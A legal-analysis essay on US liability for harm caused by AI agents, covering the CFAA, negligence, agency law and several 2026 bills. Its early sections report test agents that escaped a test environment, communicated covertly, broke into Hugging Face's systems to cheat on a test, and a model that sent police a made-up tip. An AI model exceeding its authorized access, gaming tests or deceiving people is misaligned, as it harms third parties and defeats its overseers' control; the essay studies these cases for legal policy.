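A victim's most obvious claim would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The act is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue. For the most relevant kind of claim, a victim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorization or beyond the access it had, and obtained information. The victim must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The definition of "protected" is broad and includes computers used in interstate commerce.

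Hugging Face could prove most of this easily. It had not authorized the models' access, the models copied private data, and hiring forensic specialists and rebuilding servers would almost certainly have cost more than $5,000. The statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an attack as a loss.

Hacking law is difficult to apply to these break-ins because it assumes a human intended them, as Sokhansanj (2026) observed in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* Courts generally determine a company's intent from what the people acting for it intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have decided to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff did want their models to break into a target inside the test, but OpenAI was entitled to attack that target.

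Some people have compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread out of control and disabled part of the early internet. Robert Morris, the student who released it, was convicted under the hacking law even though he had not meant to cause so much damage. An appeals court held in 1991 that the government had to prove he intended to gain unauthorized access, not that he intended the damage. That distinction helps OpenAI because, unlike Morris, who wrote his program to enter other people's computers, it tried, though inadequately, to keep its models out of them.

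One part of the act covers reckless damage, but only by someone who intentionally accessed the computer. A company that knew a test was dangerous and ran it anyway could therefore still fall outside the act.

The hacking law punishes people and organizations, and no established rule lets a court treat the reasoning in an AI agent's notes as its owner's state of mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quoted one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", while other agents refused to take part. If a human employee had written that before continuing, a prosecutor would show it to the jury. Anthropic similarly listed "recklessness" among its models' failings. The agents' notes are less useful as evidence of intent than as evidence of what OpenAI's staff could have seen if they had been watching.

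Prosecutors have the same problem with intent, and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, described a general consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were unlikely to violate the act. He also cited speculation that the Justice Department might be more willing to prosecute if the agents had hit critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company, but neither fact would establish intent.

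### Who does the "accessing"

On 4 August, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided a hacking case between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose browser has an optional agent that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow the agent in its store, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there. Amazon sued, and a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the agent out of customers' accounts during the case.

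The appeals court threw out that order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person or an organization. He called Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the customer was the one using it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but they never communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

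Smith also reasoned that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, a rule that applies to this statute even in civil suits. Smith added that Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) described the central issue as whether an agent's actions count as access by its developer. Smith answered no for one product on one set of facts. He did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be gaining access, whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or what counts as a loss. Because the court was reviewing a temporary order, it ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and the case went back to the trial judge.

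The ruling would not necessarily help OpenAI. No customer was using its agents, which ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure in a test OpenAI had set up. If a person must be behind the access, it could only be OpenAI. Hugging Face would then have a better argument on access than Amazon did, but it would still have to prove intent. Amazon had stronger evidence of intent, because Perplexity knew where its agent was going and had been told to stop.

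Neither dispute presents the harder case, in which an agent breaks into a system without anyone intending it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's database to compare fares. Under Smith's reasoning, the customer may be the person who accessed the database, but did not do so intentionally. The developer did not intend the access either, and it may not have accessed anything unless it had more control than Perplexity did. The airline would have no claim against either of them under this provision.

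### Suing for negligence

Negligence is Hugging Face's most promising claim because it does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and OpenAI's own account would help it prove two of them.

The evidence of breach is unusually good. As early as late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating through an unauthorized message board and getting onto the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' behavior was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

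OpenAI's best defense is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested. The company could also argue that safeguards would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do without them. That argument is stronger for filters that block an attack, which would distort the measurement, than for a monitor that alerts staff when a model reaches the internet, which would not. Delangue told Forlini that monitoring agents' logs was basic practice.

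OpenAI might reply that other companies were no more careful. Anthropic has admitted that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs in real time, which would support this argument. But common practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most of the industry had not adopted them. Hugging Face could make little use of OpenAI's new monitoring rules, because federal courts do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safety measures the defendant adopted after the accident. Evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May would still be admissible.

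**Causation** is also easier to prove here than in most AI cases. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas says the main challenges AI poses for tort law are causation and foreseeability, because models are opaque and fail in unpredictable ways. But OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That conclusion would make it harder for the company to argue in court that monitoring would have made no difference.

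Harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant could not have predicted exactly how it would happen, as long as the general kind of harm was predictable. An attack on an outside system is a predictable result of letting models trained in hacking reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the early signals in OpenAI's report. Members of Congress have looked for similar evidence about Anthropic. The Office of Rep. Casar asked in a letter whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. The answers would affect a negligence suit by any of the three organizations.

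**Duty and damage** are the weak points because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses could not recover income lost to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face's known losses are staff time, specialists' fees and the cost of rebuilding servers. It could argue that the models damaged its property by corrupting machines it had to rebuild. OpenAI would reply that the hardware still worked and the public datasets were intact. Courts have disagreed about whether harm to data counts as property damage.

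The hacking law was written to compensate this sort of loss, but it requires intent. A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent, but negligence law often excludes such losses. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore recover nothing, even if it was clearly the victim, the intruder was identified and there was strong evidence of carelessness.

Even if Hugging Face got past this obstacle, it might not recover all its losses. In most states a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces its damages, and the models exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have fixed them.

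Product liability is a poor alternative because it applies to those who sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the break-in.

### Treating the agent as an employee

If OpenAI had hired a human security tester who broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, Hugging Face could sue the tester. If the tester had been doing the job at the time, OpenAI would be vicariously liable too.

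If an AI agent replaces the tester, OpenAI cannot be vicariously liable for the agent's actions, because software cannot commit a tort. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* of agency law, an influential summary of the rules on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In law, an "agent" is a person or organization, so the industry's use of the word for software has no legal effect.

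A court could extend the rule. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) is an early attempt to apply the law of principals and agents to AI systems, starting from the *Restatements*. But a judge who treated the model as an employee would face two more questions.

One unsettled question is what would count as a wrong by the model. A court judging a human tester asks what a reasonable person would have done, or whether the tester meant to break in. There is no accepted standard for a reasonable AI agent. A judge could ask whether the conduct would have been wrongful if a human had done it. That would avoid having to decide what the software intended, but it would be a new rule.

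The other question is whether the model was doing its job. Employers are usually liable for an employee's deliberate wrongs if the employee acted at least partly to serve them, but not if the employee acted only for personal reasons. OpenAI's models were trying to complete an assigned test, which favors Hugging Face, but they were cheating in ways that OpenAI said went against the test's goals. Courts have divided over human employees on similar facts, so this question would be open even if the law treated the model as an employee.

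### Whether current law is enough

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, expect the liability law already in force to make AI safer than new rules would. The case for this view is that a company facing large damages has a reason to take care and knows more about its own systems than a regulator does. President Trump has gone further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

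The summer's events partly support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their failures without a new AI liability law, and those accounts would help a plaintiff prove negligence. State judges can also adapt the common law to new technology, as Georgetown's Paul Ohm told the Senate. But the argument depends on companies facing a real prospect of paying damages, and Hugging Face's hypothetical suit shows how uncertain that is. The president's suggestion is weaker still, because prosecutors would probably use a hacking law that requires intent. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to hold anyone accountable for agents' actions.

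Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, holds the opposing view. He warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The first problem arises when the law cannot attribute a harmful act to anyone, while the second can arise even when the responsible company is obvious. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil also wrote that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms. A company has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it can pay for.

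*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne of the law firm Carter Ledyard questioned whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties.

The Hugging Face break-in is an imperfect example of what Weil warns about, because OpenAI could be liable in negligence if a court accepted that Hugging Face had suffered a kind of loss that negligence law covers. Anthropic could be liable to the three organizations on the same condition. Both developers admitted that precautions were missing, which a plaintiff could cite as evidence of carelessness.

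The false police tip fits his description more closely. Pennsylvania law makes it a crime to knowingly give the police false information to implicate someone else, or to claim to have information about an offense while knowing that one has none. The Claude model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website had not given a description. No human at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so nobody had the knowledge the crime requires. A civil suit would also fail, because the police lost little or nothing. A suit by the developer who refused the malicious code in the British test would fail for the same reason. Conduct that could have ended badly therefore carries no penalty, although it is hard to call this a gap in compensation when there is no loss to compensate.

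Weil's warning is most convincing for a kind of incident that has not yet been publicly documented, in which a customer uses a thoroughly tested and well-monitored agent for an ordinary purpose and it breaks into a third party's systems. Nobody intended the break-in or was careless, and the software cannot be at fault. The third party would probably bear the loss unless a court treated running the agent as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Defenders of current law could point out that negligence has always left victims to bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. However, a victim can often recover from even the most careful employer if a human employee breaks in while doing the employer's work, and loses that claim if software replaces the employee.

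## Two bills on harm done by AI agents

In the first week of October 2026, members of Congress announced two plans to make companies liable for harm done by their AI agents. Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would make developers liable for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate proposal from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, covers only hacking, and a developer's liability would depend on whether it had put reasonable limits on its model. The published descriptions of both proposals are short and give the main rule of each, but not the definitions and exceptions that would decide many lawsuits.

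### Who could sue under the CLAIM Act

Trahan's draft would mainly help third parties. Wu reported that it would make it easier for them to sue developers, and Law360 reported that the suits would be for damages. Third parties are in a weaker position than customers because they have no contract with the developer. If a rented agent wipes files belonging to the business that rented it, the business can at least check what the developer promised, but a stranger whose files it wipes can rely only on tort law.

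Whether customers could also use the new claim is unconfirmed. Law360's description refers to people harmed by AI systems, which could include customers.

The published descriptions also leave open who counts as a developer. One company often builds an agent on another company's model. For example, a travel start-up might pay to use an OpenAI model, connect it to a browser and a payment card, and sell it as a booking agent. Either company or both could be the developer. No description mentions claims against deployers.

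The definition of an agent would determine whether the draft helps the families suing over chatbots. The title of Trahan's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to "Harms Caused by Their Agents", so a chatbot that only talks would seem to fall outside the draft. But many chatbots now also take actions. The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT scheduled posts to appear after their son's death, although most of their complaint is about conversations.

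### What the plaintiff would have to prove

If reasonable care is no defense under the CLAIM Act, as Stanciuc reported, a plaintiff would not need to prove breach, and the two sides would have less reason to dispute what the developer tested, monitored or knew. The plaintiff would still have to show that the defendant developed the agent and that the agent caused the harm. Identifying the agent could be difficult. Hugging Face did not know whose models had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

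Even if liability doesn't depend on whether anyone was careless, the law needs some test of which harms count, because an agent can cost people money without doing anything wrong. If a shopping agent finds a cheaper supplier, the old supplier loses a customer, but few people would say the agent's developer should pay for the loss. Congress could exclude such cases in two ways.

Congress could impose strict liability for certain harms, such as physical injury, property damage and the cost of repairing computers. Courts would then look at the result and its cause. Or Congress could have courts treat the agent like an employee, so that the developer would pay if the agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it.

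These approaches lead to different results when an agent makes an innocent mistake. Suppose an agent tidying a shared database deletes a supplier's records because someone had mislabeled them as duplicates. If a careful employee would have done the same, the employee would not have committed a tort, so the supplier would get nothing under the second approach. Under strict liability, the developer would pay if the statute covered lost data.

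It is unclear from published descriptions which approach Trahan chose. The word "misconduct" in the draft's name suggests the employee approach, because an accident is not misconduct. This is weak evidence, since the word may have been chosen partly to make the name spell CLAIM.

The employee approach would require Congress to address the fact that software cannot commit a tort. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two solutions. Courts could pretend that the agent was human and judge its behavior by human standards, or legislators could give agents legal duties of their own, so that the company would be liable for an actual wrong. LawAI prefers the second because the pretense may lead courts to overlook important differences between AI systems and people.

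Treating an agent's act as a person's works well for an ordinary break-in. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown's Paul Ohm suggested taking the reports on the Hugging Face incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison is less useful when an agent does something no human could. An agent might read 10,000 web pages in an hour and miss a notice on one of them that prohibits automated access. A court would learn little by considering what a reasonable person would have noticed at that speed.

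### Defenses and damages in the CLAIM Act

The defenses in Trahan's draft are unconfirmed. A developer would want courts to reduce the damages awarded to victims who had protected their systems poorly, as most states do in negligence cases and many do in strict product liability cases. It would also want a defense for cases in which a user deliberately used the agent to harm someone, because otherwise it could owe damages for a crime that its customer planned.

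Which losses the draft covers is also unconfirmed. This could matter more to a company like Hugging Face than the rule on care. If the final bill removed the need to prove carelessness but did not override courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss, a judge could still dismiss the suit. The published descriptions do not mention punitive damages, caps on damages or preemption of state law either.

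### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley announced his plan on 29 September, and he and Murphy issued news releases about it on 1 October. Accounts differ on whether they had formally introduced the bill by then. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had. Roll Call called the legislation upcoming, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to introduce it. In his release, which Targeted News Service carried, Hawley said only that the senators had "announced" it. None of these accounts includes a bill number.

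The senators want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to cover the operators and developers of AI agents, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. In the fullest account, from a Taiwanese news service, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that both groups could face criminal and civil liability, under different tests.

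**Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew or should have known that the agent was able to hack. At present, federal prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The bill would not require developers to have known those facts.

Leading developers could rarely deny that knowledge, because they test their models' hacking ability and often publish the results. The recent incidents would make denying it even harder. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law who specializes in privacy and AI, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known this was possible. Kajunju was arguing that companies may already have the knowledge that current law requires, but the argument fits the senators' bill better, because knowing that agents sometimes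 break into systems is different from knowing about a particular break-in.

If developers cannot dispute what they knew, most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. According to Roll Call, however, Hawley wanted companies to be liable for *reckless* design, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a company that should have known of a risk may only have been careless.

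A developer that never tests whether its agent can hack may not be reckless, because it does not know about the danger. Under the wording that 葉 reported, it would still be liable if a reasonable developer would have run the test. A recklessness rule could therefore discourage companies from testing, while a "should have known" rule would give them a reason to test. The bill would have to specify which rule applies, and whether the same rule applies to criminal charges and civil suits.

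According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. This wording is odd because recklessness is a state of mind, which the law does not recognize in software. Hawley's version is easier to apply because it would make users liable for deploying an agent recklessly. Under either version, a customer who gave an agent an ordinary task and had no reason to expect hacking would probably not be liable.

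The published accounts do not define "operator." The term could mean the person who instructs the agent, the business that runs the agent for its customers, or both. A company that tests its own agent, as OpenAI did, might be both developer and operator.

### Prison, fines and private lawsuits

According to Murphy's news release, the bill would force developers to prioritize safety "or Face Prison Time". 葉 reports that Murphy said executives could be jailed if their products caused damage. No published account explains which executives would be responsible, or whether prosecutors would have to show that an executive knew about the missing safeguards.

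The penalties are also unconfirmed. Under the existing hacking law, maximum sentences for a first offense range from one year for simple unauthorized access to ten years or more for the most serious conduct. The senators could apply those sentences to developers and operators or set new ones.

Prison for failing to take reasonable care would be unusual but not new. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to negligently pollute a river. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Edward Hanousek, an Alaska railroad supervisor, after a backhoe operator on his project ruptured an oil pipeline. Hanousek, who was off duty and at home when it happened, received six months in prison. His case suggests that courts would not automatically reject criminal liability for careless developers. But it is much easier to recognize the danger of digging beside an oil pipeline than to tell when an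 AI model's safeguards are inadequate. A defendant could argue that "reasonable safeguards" is too vague to tell people what the criminal law requires of them.

The existing law lets hacking victims sue, usually within two years, but a sentence that Congress added in 2001 bars suits under that law for the negligent design of software. A claim that a developer failed to build reasonable safeguards into its model looks very much like a negligent design claim. For victims to benefit from the developer provision, the senators would have to remove that sentence or make an exception to it. No published account mentions either change.

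The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general pursue operators and developers, 葉 reported. Involving the states would be a substantial change because federal prosecutors now bring the criminal cases under this law. A state could act even if the Justice Department declined to.

LaCasse reported that Ohm proposed a different amendment to the same law. It would let people sue both developers and deployers for damages if an agent committed a cyberattack, and would make those companies strictly liable if an AI-related cyber incident caused serious physical injury or death. The right to sue is closer to the CLAIM Act than to the senators' bill because it would depend on the agent's attack.

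Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, agreed that current law does not fit these incidents but doubted that changing it would help. He told Johnson that laws like the hacking statute are supposed to be neutral about technology. The statute punishes unauthorized access whether someone uses a stolen password or a self-spreading program. A section on AI agents would depart from that neutrality and could go out of date if the meaning of "agent" changed.

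### How the two triggers differ

Trahan's draft would base liability mainly on what the agent did and whom it harmed, while the Hawley-Murphy bill would base it mainly on what the developer did before the agent acted. For example, if a developer took every sensible precaution and its agent still broke into a stranger's system, the stranger could sue the developer under Trahan's draft. The stranger could not sue under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

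An agent can also cause harm without hacking. It might invent accusations about a local business and post them on dozens of review sites. The senators' bill would not apply, however careless the developer had been, but the CLAIM Act could apply if it covers lost business and damage to a reputation.

The two proposals would also require different evidence. To prove what an agent did, a plaintiff needs records of its actions, some of which may be on the victim's own computers. To prove that safeguards were inadequate, the plaintiff needs the developer's test results, internal warnings and records of decisions about release. Developers would hold almost all of that evidence, and collecting it could take years. Prosecutors could use search warrants and grand juries, but they would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

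The proposals may also differ on misuse by customers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described the senators as seeking to hold the makers and users of advanced models liable for the models' misuse. At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described a model that guided attackers into a water facility's control network and tried to get past its logins more than 2,800 times, according to 葉. Existing law already covers the attackers in such a case. The senators' bill would also make the developer liable if its safeguards were inadequate. The White House's March framework would rule out that kind of responsibility for other people's misuse.

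### What "reasonable limits" would mean in court

A court would first have to decide what kind of limit the law requires. Stanciuc described limits on a model's hacking skills, while 葉 described safeguards to prevent hacking. A developer can limit skills by leaving certain material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse some requests. Safeguards could also include blocking internet access, offering the strongest version only to approved customers, and alerting staff when an agent does something suspicious. A company with a highly skilled model and excellent monitoring might therefore meet a requirement for safeguards but not a limit on skills.

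The court would then weigh the cost of a missing safeguard against the harm it could have prevented. Learned Hand, the judge who had decided the tugboat case, expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk without eliminating it, *P* is the amount by which the probability would fall.

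Suppose monitoring an agent costs $300,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $40 million break-in from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.02 × $40 million, or $800,000, so a company that skipped the monitoring would be careless. If the monitoring only reduced the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the expected saving would be $200,000. The company could then reasonably skip it, and under the senators' bill the victim would have no claim based on the lack of monitoring.

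Real cases would be much harder because nobody knows these probabilities well. For example, the rate of unsanctioned actions in the British test may be a poor guide to the risk from a commercial product with all its safety filters on. Expert witnesses could defend very different numbers, and a jury would have to choose between them.

The burden of a limit also includes the useful work it prevents. A security team may need a model to exploit a weakness in the team's own network to test whether an attacker could. A model that refuses to do this is safer if an attacker uses it, but less useful to the security team. Courts would have to decide how much of that usefulness a developer must give up, or whether checking customers' identities would be enough.

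Companies would probably point to common practice and to the voluntary safety commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should implement, according to Roll Call. A developer that followed it would have some evidence of care, while one that signed it and then ignored it would be harder to defend. But as the tugboat case showed, neither common practice nor the commitment would be conclusive.

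A court should judge a safeguard by what was known when the company chose it. Precautions that looked adequate in April 2026 might look careless by August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-ins. For a product that developers update constantly, the court would have to decide whether to use the date of the original release, the latest update or the attack.

Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware. Users can then remove its safety limits, and the developer cannot monitor the altered copy or switch it off. 葉 reported concern at the hearing about both problems. A court could find that the original limits were reasonable because they worked until someone deliberately removed them. It could also find them unreasonable if the developer knew that users could easily remove them. The second view would come close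 to prohibiting the release of open-weight models with strong hacking skills, and senators who wanted that result could say so in the bill.

Congress could make liability more predictable by listing the factors courts should consider. In a model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) proposed factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective, including the mechanisms for human control over it. Developers would then know what to document, though juries would still have to decide how much control is enough. No published account of the senators' bill mentions a similar list.

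### A strict liability bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a second model bill in July 2026. A model bill is text that an outside group writes in the hope that legislators will adopt it. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the proposal. Its main similarity to the CLAIM Act is that a careful developer could still be liable, because victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect in the AI model.

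The model bill would apply only to catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- serious injuries to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- property damage of $1 billion or more.

Courts would measure the harm from a single event or over any 12-month period. If an accident killed 99 people and crossed none of the other thresholds, the victims' families would have to rely on existing law. The 12-month rule could cover smaller accidents if their combined harm reached a threshold. The summary does not specify whether unrelated incidents count together, which would matter for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

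The proposal covers only "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. To qualify, a model must work across several kinds of intellectual task, be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The bill would therefore apply to a small number of companies. Deployers, distributors, end users and universities would be exempt. Victims could sue individually or in class actions within six years of discovering the injury, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties.

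Developers could not avoid liability by arguing that a model had acted on its own, behaved unexpectedly or seemed to have intentions. This would rule out some of the arguments that make liability for the Hugging Face break-in difficult to establish under current law. The CLAIM Act would presumably have to do the same for agents, although its exact wording is unconfirmed.

The institute proposes making developers of open-weight models strictly liable for five years after release, including for harm from versions that other people modified, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The summary includes no foreseeability limit for developers that keep control of their models. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Developers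 could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller businesses or to force victims into private arbitration.

The CLAIM Act appears to cover far smaller losses, since no published description of it includes a minimum. None of the known break-ins of 2026 came close to the institute's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage. Hugging Face would have a claim under the model bill only if a court treated the attack as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. That seems unlikely because the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

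The model bill is broader in another respect, because it is not confined to agents. It could apply if terrorists carried out an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot had helped them develop. Trahan's draft might not cover that case, because the chatbot would only have given advice, and a court might find that the terrorists, not the developer, had caused the harm. The institute gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the danger it has in mind, so its bill would apparently treat the AI model as a cause even when humans carried out the attack.

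The institute's bill would add to existing claims without replacing any. A family could sue for both strict liability and negligence, and fall back on negligence if the harm fell below the thresholds. Whether the CLAIM Act would also preserve state-law claims for people harmed by agents is unconfirmed.

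## The AI LEAD Act and AI systems as products

Unlike the two October proposals on agents, the AI LEAD Act has a complete public text. Dick Durbin of Illinois and Josh Hawley introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Jamie Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith, wrote that US courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which often ruled out strict liability. The bill would overturn that approach nationwide.

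### Which software and which harms

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines an AI system as software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions in pursuit of an objective. The software must also influence actions or decisions through machine learning, certain kinds of model, or any other "algorithmic or computational methods", including ones that never change.

Every program is a computational method, so the second condition excludes almost nothing. A spreadsheet that a bank uses to approve loans would qualify, and so would a navigation app that follows fixed rules. Barnes & Thornburg noted that the definition also covers AI components inside larger systems. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such software, even for personal use. The bill has no exemption for small firms or volunteers who write free programs.

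One argument for this breadth is that a faulty hospital program can give a patient a fatal dose whether or not it uses fixed rules. But the bill's findings discuss only AI, and its sponsors presented it as a response to chatbots, not as a general law on defective software. A narrower definition is easy to write. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, excludes conventional software that works only through predetermined rules.

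The definition of harm is also broad, covering death, physical injury, property damage, mental anguish, and financial or reputational injury. Including financial injury would remove one of the main obstacles that victims of AI break-ins face in negligence law. The definition also includes "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Lanphear asked what that means and how anyone would prove it, and the text doesn't explain either.

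### Four ways to sue a developer

The plaintiff would have to prove harm and causation in every case, plus one of the following:

| Claim | What else the plaintiff must prove | Could a careful developer lose? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The developer failed to take reasonable care in the design and, usually, a reasonable alternative design existed | No |
| Failure to warn | The developer failed to take reasonable care in its instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen | No |
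| Breach of express warranty | The system did not match a promise or description | Yes |
| Unreasonably dangerous or defective product | The system was in a dangerously defective condition when the developer sold or distributed it | Yes |

The bill's definition of "design" matters most for chatbots. It includes training, testing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Under this definition, training a chatbot to talk in a certain way would count as design, a question Judge Conway did not decide in the *Garcia* case. A developer also could not defend itself by arguing that a harmful behavior emerged without anyone designing it, although the plaintiff would still have to show carelessness.

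### A design claim after a teenager's suicide

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about wanting to die, the chatbot keeps the conversation going for weeks, and the teenager dies by suicide. To win a design claim, the parents would have to prove that the developer was careless, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving out that design made the chatbot "not reasonably safe" when the developer distributed it.

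The parents could propose a chatbot that ends such conversations after giving a crisis line, brings in a trained person, or alerts a parent. Their best evidence would be that the company already had most of the technology. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of their son's messages. If so, a safer design might only have needed to act on those flags. A safeguard the company added after the death could also help, because federal courts can admit such evidence if the company disputes that the safeguard was feasible.

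The developer would reply that these alternatives have their own dangers. Ending the conversation could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to late at night, and a sensitive filter would block students writing about *Hamlet*. A court would have to weigh these dangers. Both sides could test their claims by simulating thousands of conversations with each design and counting the failures.

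Such tests partly answer the objection that product law does not suit systems whose behavior varies. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* says that opaque and changing systems make it hard to prove both a defect and causation. It adds that scholars disagree about whether to judge a system by its average performance, its inherent risk or the user's control over it. Barnes & Thornburg questioned whether anyone could identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a product that learns.

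The point about learning is weaker for many chatbots, because the model stays the same until the company updates it, and a court could treat each update as a new distribution. The larger problem is that one version of a model can give different answers to the same message. A court can compare failure rates, but the bill does not set an acceptable rate. If the existing design fails in three of every 1,000 crisis conversations and the alternative fails in one, a jury would have to decide whether the difference makes the chatbot unsafe. The parents would then have to show that the alternative would probably have saved their child.

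Plaintiffs would not need to show an alternative design if the chatbot's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define this phrase, but the American Law Institute's commentary on product liability uses it for products that are very dangerous and have little value, such as an exploding cigar. A general-purpose chatbot that also helps with homework would probably not qualify, but an app built to simulate romance with young children might. The outcome would depend largely on whether the court judged the whole product or a single feature, because a useful product can have a feature with no worthwhile purpose.

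### Inferring a defect from what happened

If a new toaster catches fire the first time someone plugs it in, a jury can infer that it was defective without knowing which part failed. The bill would allow the same inference in design cases if the incident was of a kind that "ordinarily occurs" because of a defect and was not solely the result of other causes.

Lanphear doubts that "ordinarily" can work for AI, because a large model's output depends on its training data, its safeguards, where a company deploys it, and the prompt. The parents' difficulty is that suicide has many causes and usually has nothing to do with software. They could describe the incident more narrowly, as a chatbot encouraging a child to die, which a properly working chatbot should not do. A judge who accepted that description would probably let the jury infer a defect. The rule would be more useful to someone whose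 AI agent deleted a year of accounts while updating a calendar.

The second condition is easier to meet, because a teenager's earlier depression would rule out the inference only if it was the sole cause. Lanphear regards this as broader than the usual state rule, which requires plaintiffs to exclude other reasonable explanations. But the wording is almost identical to that of the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability.

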